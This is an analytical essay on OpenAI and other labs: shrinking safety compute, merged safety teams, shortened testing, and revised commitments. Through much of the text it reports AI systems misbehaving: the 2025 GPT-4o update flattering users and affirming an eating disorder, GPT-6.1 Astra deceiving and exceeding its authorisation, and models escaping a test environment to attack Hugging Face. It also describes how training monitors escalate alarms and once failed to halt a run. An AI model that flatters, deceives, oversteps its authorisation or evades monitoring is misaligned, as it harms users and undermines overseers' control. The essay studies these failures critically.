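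Brusco and Panunzi (2005) argue that frequent reallocation can weaken managers' incentives, since a manager who expects headquarters to take away the money a division earns has less reason to earn it. Similarly, safety researchers who could lose their chips at the next review have reason to avoid projects that need a year to produce results.

### The Superalignment team

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the new team. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend.) In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), they wrote that nobody knew how to control an AI system much smarter than people. Existing methods depended on people judging a model's answers, which they could not reliably do for such a system.

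OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to build an automated researcher about as good at alignment as a human, then use vast amounts of compute to have it work on the problem. The team also planned to deliberately train some models to misbehave, to find out whether its methods would detect it. It gave itself four years, and OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute the company had already secured.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never received close to that share. The team's regular compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, was far smaller. Researchers could request extra "flex" compute for new projects between budget meetings, but executives routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was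 among those who made the decisions.

By this account, OpenAI publicly promised the team computing power over four years, but the team still had to compete for chips every three months. It did publish some research, including experiments described in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage of chips held up the team's more ambitious ideas.

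Five sources said the team's compute shortage grew worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and then took him back. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal and did not return to work afterwards. According to the sources, nobody else on the team had enough influence to win arguments over compute. In Bower's terms, the team had lost the manager who gave its requests impetus. But one source said the shortage had troubled the team from the start. If so, the budget process was probably the original cause, and the boardroom conflict only made the shortage worse.

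In May 2024 Sutskever left OpenAI and Leike resigned. Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team he led had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI told the team's remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was dissolving the team and moving them to other groups. Leike soon joined Anthropic to do similar research.

Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. They knew what the team had asked for and what it had received, but probably knew less about competing requests. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. If the sources are right, executives turned down requests from Leike's team even though he could easily find another job and embarrass the company by leaving. Scharfstein and Stein's model would suggest that executives would placate the team instead.

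Teams outside safety also ran short of resources. Exploratory researchers complained about computing credits, and TechBriefly's *OpenAI loses safety and economics leads to rivals amid ChatGPT pivot* (2026) reports that the teams behind OpenAI's video generator, Sora, and its image generator, DALL-E, lacked resources by early 2026. OpenAI later closed Sora. We would expect this pattern if executives were favoring the projects they thought most likely to succeed, and it counts against the idea that they were singling out safety.

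### What 20% meant

OpenAI's exact words were "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team how to calculate this amount. It could mean 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1 or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Many outsiders thought the commitment was larger. A South China Morning Post headline described the project as taking a fifth of OpenAI's computing power.

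To compare these readings, suppose the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, and its total compute tripled every year after that. According to figures OpenAI gave its investors, its capacity did roughly triple in 2024 and again in 2025.

| Reading of the pledge | First year | Second year | Third year | Fourth year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all compute, including new chips | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 | 800 |
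| 20% of the 2023 amount every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% of the 2023 amount every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 1% of the 2023 amount for three years, then 17% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |
| *All the lab's compute* | *100* | *300* | *900* | *2,700* | *4,000* |

Under the most generous reading, the team would get 40 times as much compute as under the least generous. In the third year, it would get 180 units under the most generous reading and 1 unit under the least generous.

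Even a team that received 20% of the 2023 amount every year would have a rapidly shrinking share of the whole:

share after *n* years = 20% ÷ 3ⁿ

That is 6.7% after one year, 2.2% after two and 0.7% after three.

With a fixed amount of compute, the team could still repeat its 2023 experiments on models of the same size, but it was supposed to find methods for controlling the most capable systems. If a new model takes three times as much compute to run, the team can run only a third as many tests on it with the same allocation. Better chips and more efficient software offset some of this.

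The wording also makes it hard to say whether OpenAI broke its pledge. If OpenAI could leave most of the compute until the fourth year, it could not be in breach before July 2027. But that would be an odd plan for a team that meant to solve the problem by then, because the team would receive most of its compute when it had almost no time left to use the results.

### How OpenAI answered its critics

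Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike in a response on X and wrote that OpenAI needed to keep raising its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model". Kahn read their response as also describing a shift towards much more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones. Many researchers would defend that choice because they can check their ideas on a model that exists, but OpenAI had promised the compute for a different programme.

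In the US Senate's *Letter to OpenAI*, a group of senators asked whether the company would honour its 20% computing commitment and, if not, what percentage it was devoting to safety research. OpenAI replied in the summer of 2024 that it was upholding the commitment, so it did not have to give a percentage. It added that it had always intended the computing power for safety work throughout the company. Altman repeated this in an X post reproduced by NDTV, promising "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company".

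The 2023 announcement partly supports OpenAI. In it, the company called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many teams to contribute. However, it pledged the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and described its work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT as additional. Under Altman's later wording, OpenAI could count the compute for both kinds of work, including the chips it uses to screen ChatGPT conversations for harmful requests. Altman also left out the words "secured to date", and without them the promise, taken literally, is much larger. Without figures from OpenAI, outsiders can't tell whether it has kept either version.

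### Later reorganisations at OpenAI

OpenAI continued to create and disband safety teams. In October 2024 Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for AGI, resigned and his team dissolved. The team's economists moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, but Brundage did not say where the others would go, according to Fortune (2024). A month earlier, Altman had announced a team to promote OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company disbanded that team in early 2026 and transferred its seven employees. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist.

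In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that the safety teams now answer to Mia Glaese, who holds the new post of vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain took over in the interim. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

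At the end of that month, according to the Financial Times, OpenAI also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. OpenAI denied this to The Next Web (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). It said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, all reporting to Jain. In both accounts, separate senior staff handle each subject, so the dispute is mostly about whether they still make up a team. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness for about five months, moved to research on self-improving AI.

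Several senior safety staff left around this time. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Heidecke, Achiam, the head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October. But the chief revenue officer, the former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy also left that summer, as OpenAI prepared to go public, so the departures alone are weak evidence that the company was downgrading safety.

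### Whether safety teams should join research teams

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, defended the merger in a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. He wanted safety work integrated with the development of new models, with "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about products and launches. Safety staff who work beside the people training a model can object while it is still easy to change, whereas a separate team may not see the model until it is nearly finished and a delay would be expensive.

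Another argument for integration, made in The Next Web, is that colleagues can file warnings with a central team and then forget them, while the people who know the models best write none of the assessments. Integration may also ease competition for compute, because a safety experiment that is part of a training project doesn't need its own budget.

Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, a manager who is rewarded for useful models has a reason to fund safety work that improves the next release, but not research on later systems. A separate team would have more reason to do that research.

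Glaese's job now includes both kinds of task. According to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a newsletter article critical of the merger, Glaese reports to Chen, who told staff that "release cycles have come down greatly". Chen can easily see how fast research is moving, but it is hard for either of them to tell how much risk the safety teams have removed. Disagreements between research and safety may also now end with Glaese, whereas someone more senior was more likely to hear both sides when the two had separate heads.

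Splitting up the risk assessments creates a further problem. A specialist in biological risk and a specialist in cybersecurity may each judge a model acceptable without anyone considering the risks together. Jain could consider them together if all the specialists report to her, as OpenAI says they do, but she would need enough time and enough authority to delay a release that her superiors wanted.

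The merged organisation did slow down soon afterwards. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused some of its training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It was also moving safety and alignment work to its newly secured systems ahead of other research. One reason was early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. The other was that OpenAI's models had already escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Because OpenAI had both reasons at once, nobody can say whether the evidence about Astra would have been enough on its own.

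### Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft's ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's AI principles, had about 30 members in 2020. Microsoft cut it to about seven in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and eliminated it in March 2023 during a round of 10,000 layoffs. Platformer reported at the time that John Montgomery, a Microsoft vice president, had told the team in October that senior executives were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly.

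The larger of Microsoft's two cuts to its ethics staff came a month before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT's success can't have caused it. Microsoft was acting on what it expected from OpenAI's models, which suggests that a company may reassign or lay off ethics staff in anticipation of a product as well as in response to one. The second cut came after the release, when Microsoft was adding OpenAI's technology to its search engine and office software.

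Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets the company's rules, and said it had been adding people who worked on responsible AI in its product teams. In a 2024 report, it counted more than 400 people working on responsible AI, over half of them full time. So its total effort may have grown even though it eliminated a specialist team. But the count doesn't show whether anyone took over the work of meeting with designers to discuss what could go wrong.

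In November 2023, Meta split up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to the group building its generative AI products. The company said they would continue to work on responsible development. Much as at OpenAI in 2024, the specialists kept their jobs but lost a manager whose main task was to argue for their work.

*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. It proposes the term "ethics suppression" for cases where a company keeps its ethics reviewers but they lose their influence over decisions, perhaps because they have less time, cannot overrule anyone, or share responsibility with too many other departments. The study draws on public documents and reports about four companies with well-known disputes, so it can't show how common the problem is. Frimpong also accepts that some companies may keep strong oversight under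 competitive pressure.

### Falling shares and falling amounts

The share of a lab's resources that goes to its safety team is a better guide to the lab's priorities than the amount, because it reflects how executives chose to divide new chips and staff. But the amount better indicates what the team can do. A lab that gives its safety team 5% of 1,000 units of computing power can run more safety experiments than one that gives 20% of 100, though it may also be building models that need more study.

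The number of people working on AGI safety at OpenAI, and their share of its staff, appear to have fallen in 2024. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher there, as saying that only about 16 of roughly 30 such people were left. OpenAI was hiring quickly and had about 2,000 employees by the end of the year, so 16 people would have been less than 1% of its staff. Kokotajlo had resigned in April, and his rough count did not include everyone who worked on the safety of existing products. Goldman also notes that some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects. OpenAI said it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

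Rohin Shah, Seb Farquhar and Anca Dragan, who worked on safety at Google DeepMind, wrote in August 2024 that their AGI safety and alignment group had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far that year. The group had therefore nearly doubled since the start of 2023, but these figures do not show whether it grew faster than the rest of the company.

Researchers who change employers complicate the comparison further. Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic left the industry with the same number of safety researchers. Scandinaro moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. A count at one lab can therefore make the whole field appear to be shrinking or growing when people are only moving between companies.

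In August 2026, OpenAI gave a more recent compute figure, but only for one safeguard, its expanded monitoring of models during training and testing. Simple detectors watch a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which can alert staff. OpenAI estimated that this added about 20% to the compute needed to run the monitored models. That percentage has a different base from the one in the 2023 pledge, though the two are easy to confuse. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that the company did not say how much of its total compute it monitors.

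If the monitored work takes up a tenth of OpenAI's compute, monitoring uses 2% of the total. At the company's 2025 capacity of 1.9 gigawatts, that would be about 0.038 gigawatts, or nearly a fifth of its 2023 capacity. OpenAI could now be using about as much compute for this one safeguard as it once seemed to promise the Superalignment team, though it is a small share of the current total. Monitoring can catch a model that misbehaves today, but it doesn't replace the team's research on how people could control a much smarter one.

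OpenAI also funds monitoring differently, by requiring it whenever its researchers train or evaluate its most capable models with tools. Spending on monitoring therefore rises with the amount of work, and the people responsible for it don't have to compete with a product team for resources every quarter. OpenAI could still reduce the cost by monitoring fewer models and tasks, and alignment researchers still have to request chips for their own experiments.

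## How user growth changes testing and release decisions

Before releasing a model, a lab tests it and decides whether the results are good enough. A large user base affects both steps. The lab can try a new version on thousands of customers, find out within days whether they like it, and count how many come back. Customers and investors also come to expect new models on schedule, which makes long tests harder to justify. And if testers miss a fault, hundreds of millions of people may encounter it within a week.

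### From training to release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated the models in ChatGPT that spring. Engineers further trained an existing model on examples of good answers, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that score well. The score combined several signals, including whether an answer was correct, whether it was safe and whether users liked it. Staff often tested many small changes separately before combining them into one candidate model.

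The candidate then went through four kinds of check. The last was an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their responses with those of people using the old one.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April 2025 update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Standard questions on maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | Experienced model designers' impressions after long use | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |
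| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm that a malicious user could do, plus questions on subjects such as suicide | Nothing that stopped the release |
| A/B tests | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, usage patterns | Users seemed to like it |

At OpenAI, only the safety evaluations could normally block a launch. The company also tested for hallucination (making things up) and deception, but used the results more to track progress than to stop releases. Models that might be more capable than any earlier model had to pass further tests, such as tests of whether they could help someone build a biological weapon.

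Under these rules, a tester who found that the model would provide a dangerous recipe could stop a launch, but a tester who found it oddly eager to please could only try to persuade whoever made the decision.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with them too readily, and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a Bloomberg report that a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations about going hungry and received them.

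By Sunday OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong. That night they changed the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

One cause of the flattery was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone.

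An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If the main signal has weight *w* and users' ratings have the remaining weight, the honest answer leads by

*w*(8 − 6) + (1 − *w*)(5 − 9) = 6*w* − 4

Training therefore favours honesty only while *w* is above two-thirds. Suppose three teams each propose a change that reduces *w* by five percentage points.

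| Changes included | Weight of main signal | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 7.40 | 6.60 |
| Any one | 75% | 7.25 | 6.75 |
| All three | 65% | 6.95 | 7.05 |

Each team can truthfully report that its own change did no harm. OpenAI hasn't published its weights, and its other changes involved memory and fresher data, so the real interaction was more complicated. But the example shows why a lab has to test the combined model for each fault it wants to avoid, even if each change passed on its own.

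### Why OpenAI released it

OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy. Its staff had discussed the risk for some time, and some researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. By OpenAI's account, no expert tester explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style.

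A few people thought an update felt wrong, although its test results were good, and the company had to decide whether to hold it back. It released the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI employees told Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries, for a New York Times investigation published in November 2025, that the team responsible for the model's behaviour had found the new version too eager to validate users. In the A/B test, however, people preferred it and were more likely to come back the next day. If the employees are right, the testers had identified the problem, but OpenAI's managers gave more weight to the usage figures.

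Those figures could not have revealed this fault, however many users took part. Suppose 10,000 people try a new version and 5,500 prefer it. Ten of the 5,500 are in a dangerous state of mind, and they prefer it because it encourages them. The test counts these ten as satisfied, and a larger test would only make the company more confident that users were pleased.

OpenAI promised to consider blocking a release over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even when the evidence was hard to quantify and the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add a test for sycophancy, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even minor updates. The programmer Willison (2025) called the company's first explanation "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good engineering report on a service failure. In the second, OpenAI was unusually frank about the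 process but did not name the people who made the decision.

### Targets for return visits

The Times also reported that in October 2025, after OpenAI had made ChatGPT less agreeable, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The goals attached to his message included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

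OpenAI had said that August that it did not judge ChatGPT by how much time people spent on it, but did look at whether they came back, because that showed it was useful. This is often true, since someone who gets help with a spreadsheet on Monday may well return with another problem on Tuesday. But people who have become dependent on the chatbot also return, and a count of daily users includes both groups without separating them. A manager who has to raise that count by December has a reason to resist any change that makes the model less pleasant to talk to.

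Advertising could strengthen that incentive, because a company can show more ads to people who visit more often. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 over the introduction of ads in ChatGPT. She compared the company's path to Facebook's and argued that users had given ChatGPT an unprecedented "archive of human candor", according to Tech Brew (2026).

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other state attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. The states still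 have to prove their allegations. If a court orders OpenAI to hand over internal documents, they may show how often its managers put usage figures ahead of testers' objections.

### Shorter tests in 2024 and 2025

GPT-4o's original launch, in May 2024, had also been hurried. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressured to complete new tests for catastrophic risks in about a week to meet a launch date the company's leaders had already chosen. One person said OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

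In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, reported that staff and outside testers now had days for work that used to take months. Testers had six months to examine GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one said it took two months to discover some of its dangerous capabilities. Some testers of o3, a later model designed to reason through hard problems, had less than a week. OpenAI said that automated tests had made its process more efficient and that it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

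OpenAI's defence has some merit. A computer can run overnight a set of questions that would have taken a team weeks, and a small update may need less testing than a new kind of model. But o3 was not a small update, and automated tests mostly look for faults that someone has already thought of. The discovery that took two months is a better argument for long tests than any comparison of how long models were tested.

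Frimpong uses the term "temporal compression" to describe how, as development speeds up, a review can become a procedure that staff complete without time to think about what they find.

User growth probably contributed to the shorter tests, but the evidence does not isolate its effect. The Financial Times's sources mainly blamed competition, which was growing over the same period. For example, Google's Gemini 3 was a strong rival when OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Briefly's *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* reports that executives denied GPT-5.2 was specifically a response to Gemini 3 and said it had taken many months to develop. They also said they were proud of how fast they released models.

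### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI was releasing models even faster by September 2026. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that the company launched GPT-6 Astra early that month and two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, a few weeks later. But it had also added new checks. OpenAI's safety overview for Astra describes an alignment evaluation that a model like Astra must pass before the company's own staff can use it. According to The Next Web (2026), OpenAI had delayed Astra over the model's hacking abilities, then released it to a limited set of organisations and, within days, to ChatGPT's paying users.

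OpenAI confirmed on 28 September, one day before its annual developer conference, that it had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to AFP's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than its predecessor but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done. Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026) includes her explanation and a Wall Street Journal report that the model was also more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests.

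This is what OpenAI had promised after the GPT-4o update. In April 2025 a poor result for deception would not normally have stopped a launch, but in September 2026 a similar problem did. That decision is evidence that a lab with a huge user base need not become more permissive.

The cancellation was a fairly easy test of that promise, though. OpenAI's customers had received GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier, so few of them would have left over the lack of an upgrade. Sam Altman had also just joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development, and the company was under scrutiny for experimental systems that had escaped their limits. Releasing a model that misreported its own actions would have been embarrassing that week. OpenAI would face a harder decision if a rival had just overtaken it and the faulty model was the only one it could release in response.

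### Normalisation of deviance

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the 1986 Space Shuttle disaster, explains how careful people can come to accept a warning sign. Engineers who examined used booster rockets found that hot gas had eroded some of the O-rings, the rubber seals that closed the rockets' joints. The design did not allow for this erosion, but the shuttles had returned safely, so the engineers analysed the damage and judged a certain amount acceptable. When they found more erosion after later flights, they analysed that too and again found reasons to continue.

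Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. People depart from a standard, nothing terrible happens, and they gradually come to see the departure as normal. They need not be reckless or break any rules. In Vaughan's account, NASA's managers followed their procedures and sincerely believed the launch was safe.

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters, argued against launching in freezing weather the next morning. NASA had originally required the engineers responsible for a flight to show that it was safe, but by then anyone who wanted to stop a flight had to show that it was unsafe. The Thiokol engineers could not prove that the seals would fail, and managers overruled them. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven astronauts died.

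Before the Challenger disaster, the space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, but this was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. If every flight had a one in 25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still be 0.96²⁴, or about 38%. An AI lab that has released a dozen models without a catastrophe has even less evidence about the next one, because the next one is more capable. OpenAI acknowledged a version of this point in September 2026 by adding a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

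### Rasmussen's model of drift

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described the same danger more generally in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured an organisation's daily work as a point moving within a space with three boundaries. If the organisation becomes too inefficient, it crosses the first and goes bankrupt. If it asks too much of its staff, it crosses the second and they can't do the work. If it crosses the third, accidents happen.

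Managers cut costs and time to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier ways to do their jobs to avoid exhaustion. Both pressures tend to move the work towards the third boundary, beyond which accidents happen. People notice costs and tiredness every day, but often discover how close they were to an accident only by having one. A safety campaign counters these pressures for a while, and then they resume.

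Backup systems can hide a shrinking safety margin. Suppose a lab has expert testers, automated tests and live monitoring. A manager cuts the expert testing and sees no bad result, because the automated tests catch the next fault. Another manager then narrows the automated tests and relies on monitoring. Each cut seems harmless while the other protections work, but together the two cuts have removed most of the safety margin.

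User growth adds to the pressure on an AI lab to release often. It also leaves less margin for error, because each fault reaches more people. A lab can therefore have an accident even if it hasn't shortened its tests.

Rasmussen recommended making the boundary visible to the people doing the work and helping them learn to cope near it, rather than repeatedly urging them to be careful. At a lab, that could mean showing managers how many serious faults the last five releases had and how long staff took to find them after launch. But his model is a diagram without units, so a lab can't use it to calculate whether ten days of testing is enough.

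### The 2026 paper on AI labs

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that frontier labs are vulnerable to the process Vaughan described. They compare the labs with the organisations behind three disasters: *Challenger*, the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019. They identify four mechanisms in these cases and look for each in AI development.

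The first mechanism is pressure to produce, which at NASA came from a launch schedule that had already slipped. The second is false confidence based on past success. The third is structural secrecy, in which ordinary divisions of work stop information from reaching the people who need it. Barkett and colleagues use the example of Three Mile Island, where operators had developed informal ways of handling small faults without systematically reporting them, and did not understand what was happening when a relief valve stuck open. The fourth is the loss of independent oversight. Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work for the aviation regulator, and software that could push the plane's nose down relied on a single sensor.

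The comparison is useful for generating questions, but it can't establish how likely an AI disaster is. Barkett and colleagues chose these cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and the investigations took place because the cases ended in disaster. To learn how dangerous the four mechanisms are, researchers would also need to study organisations that faced the same pressures and had no accident. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases show how the mechanisms work but not how often they lead to failure.

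The paper's evidence about AI labs is also indirect. Barkett and colleagues point to safety researchers who resigned, changes in the labs' policies, and models that passed their tests but later behaved badly. They concede that this evidence would also fit organisations learning under difficult conditions, and that "consistency is not proof". AI researchers discuss these risks far more openly than NASA's or Boeing's staff did at a comparable stage, but Barkett and colleagues argue that awareness alone isn't enough.

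They do suggest a way to tell learning from normalisation. A lab that is learning should change its policies after new information about safety, while one that is normalising risk should change them after competitive events, such as a rival's launch. An investigator could judge changes in the length of safety testing the same way. A lab may be learning if it drops a test because it has found nothing in twenty models, but probably isn't if it drops the test the week after a competitor releases something better.

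The GPT-4o update partly fits the theory. Much like the Thiokol engineers, the uneasy testers would have needed numbers to stop it, and the researchers studying emotional reliance had no formal part in the release. But OpenAI withdrew the update within days and changed its rules, whereas NASA kept flying with damaged seals for years. Calling it normalisation would require a longer history, such as a series of updates in which testers noticed growing flattery and managers accepted it each time.

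### The dispute over iterative deployment

OpenAI generally answers criticism of its releases by pointing to iterative deployment, its policy of releasing systems in stages and correcting them based on what it learns from their use. It explained its reasoning in a March 2025 post quoted in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* by the commentator Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi. The company had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap, so it treated weak systems with great caution and initially withheld GPT-2, a 2019 language model. It now expected a series of gradually more useful systems, and argued that in that case the way to make the next one safe is "to learn from the current system".

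The GPT-4o update supports this argument. OpenAI's tests had missed the fault, which staff recognised after two days of public use. Staff also learned how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which they could not have learned from laboratory tests. This use had been less common a year earlier.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, thought the March post misrepresented the company's history. He regarded its cautious, staged release of GPT-2 as an early example of iterative deployment. His larger concern, according to Fortune (2025), was that the post tilted OpenAI towards releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. This resembles the reversed burden of proof that Vaughan found at NASA.

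David Robinson went further when he resigned from OpenAI in October 2026. He had worked there for three and a half years, led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework (its policy on catastrophic risks) and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a detailed Chinese account of the essay, reports his main argument that a company that improves by finding and fixing failures is bound to have them periodically, and that these failures get bigger as its systems become more powerful.

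His example came from that summer. After its models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, but they soon failed again. A monitoring system raised an alarm but did not shut the model down, and staff stopped the training run by hand two and a half hours later.

Robinson wanted labs to operate more like nuclear plants, with several layers of protection and slow planning, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. He had never met an OpenAI colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). He also wanted researchers to find ways to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching, before anyone builds much more powerful ones. He told Simon (2026),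 in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that the problem was the company's culture.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Some online commenters suggested that people who leave AI companies on grounds of conscience should disclose how much stock they have sold, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). Such a disclosure might explain why Robinson could afford to leave, but it would not show whether he is right about the failures.

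The two sides are closer on that point than they appear. OpenAI accepted in 2025 that its tests would not catch everything and that it would sometimes learn of a fault from users. Robinson accepts that learning of faults this way worked while they were small. They disagree about whether the company will be able to notice and undo the next serious failure.

Flattery was easy to notice because users complained. OpenAI could restore the old model in a day, though it could not undo any harm to people who had already acted on bad advice. If a model helped someone make a weapon, withdrawing the model would not destroy the weapon. A model that behaved well whenever it detected a test, and waited for an opportunity to misbehave, might give users nothing to complain about. A lab also cannot rely on learning from release if the failure happens before release, as it did at Hugging Face.

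Nuclear safety methods would not solve all of this either. Engineers can add backup pumps because they know what happens when a pump fails, but nobody understands AI models that well. Labs will learn some things about how a model behaves among hundreds of millions of people only when those people use it.

A lab can still control how much it risks to get that knowledge. Barkett and colleagues recommend that it expand a release to more users only when it has positive evidence of safety, and that the people who can halt a release be independent of those who want to ship it. What the lab measured in the early stages would matter more than how many users it included. OpenAI tried its GPT-4o update on a small group in April 2025, and might have stopped there if it had measured flattery as well as approval.

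## How written safety commitments are revised after practice has changed

Companies often rewrite their official strategy to fit what they are already doing. Burgelman found that corporate strategy changed after staff had started projects outside it. Among AI labs, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all reworded well-known safety commitments between February 2025 and July 2026, in some cases after their practice had already changed.

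Success makes a lab's old safety commitments awkward because they become more expensive to keep. A lab with no customers gives up little when it promises to hold back a dangerous model, but once millions of people pay for its products, keeping that promise could cost it a great deal of revenue. More people also compare the wording of the commitments with the lab's conduct. Plaintiffs can quote it in court, investors can complain that the lab misled them, and some American states now require large developers to publish their safety frameworks.

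A lab whose practice no longer matches its policy can change the practice, tolerate the mismatch or change the policy. Changing the policy can be the honest choice, since outsiders learn more from an accurate policy than from a strict one that the lab ignores. But it also removes the standard they could have used to criticise the lab.

### How to tell learning from erosion

A lab that has learned from experience and a lab that wants to escape an obligation will probably give similar explanations. Four questions help to separate learning from erosion, which here means a revision that mainly frees the company from an inconvenient duty:

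- Did the change come as the old rule was about to bind, that is, to stop the company from doing something it wanted to do?
- Did it weaken an obligation, or replace it with one that outsiders can check?
- Who approved it?
- Did the company announce it plainly?

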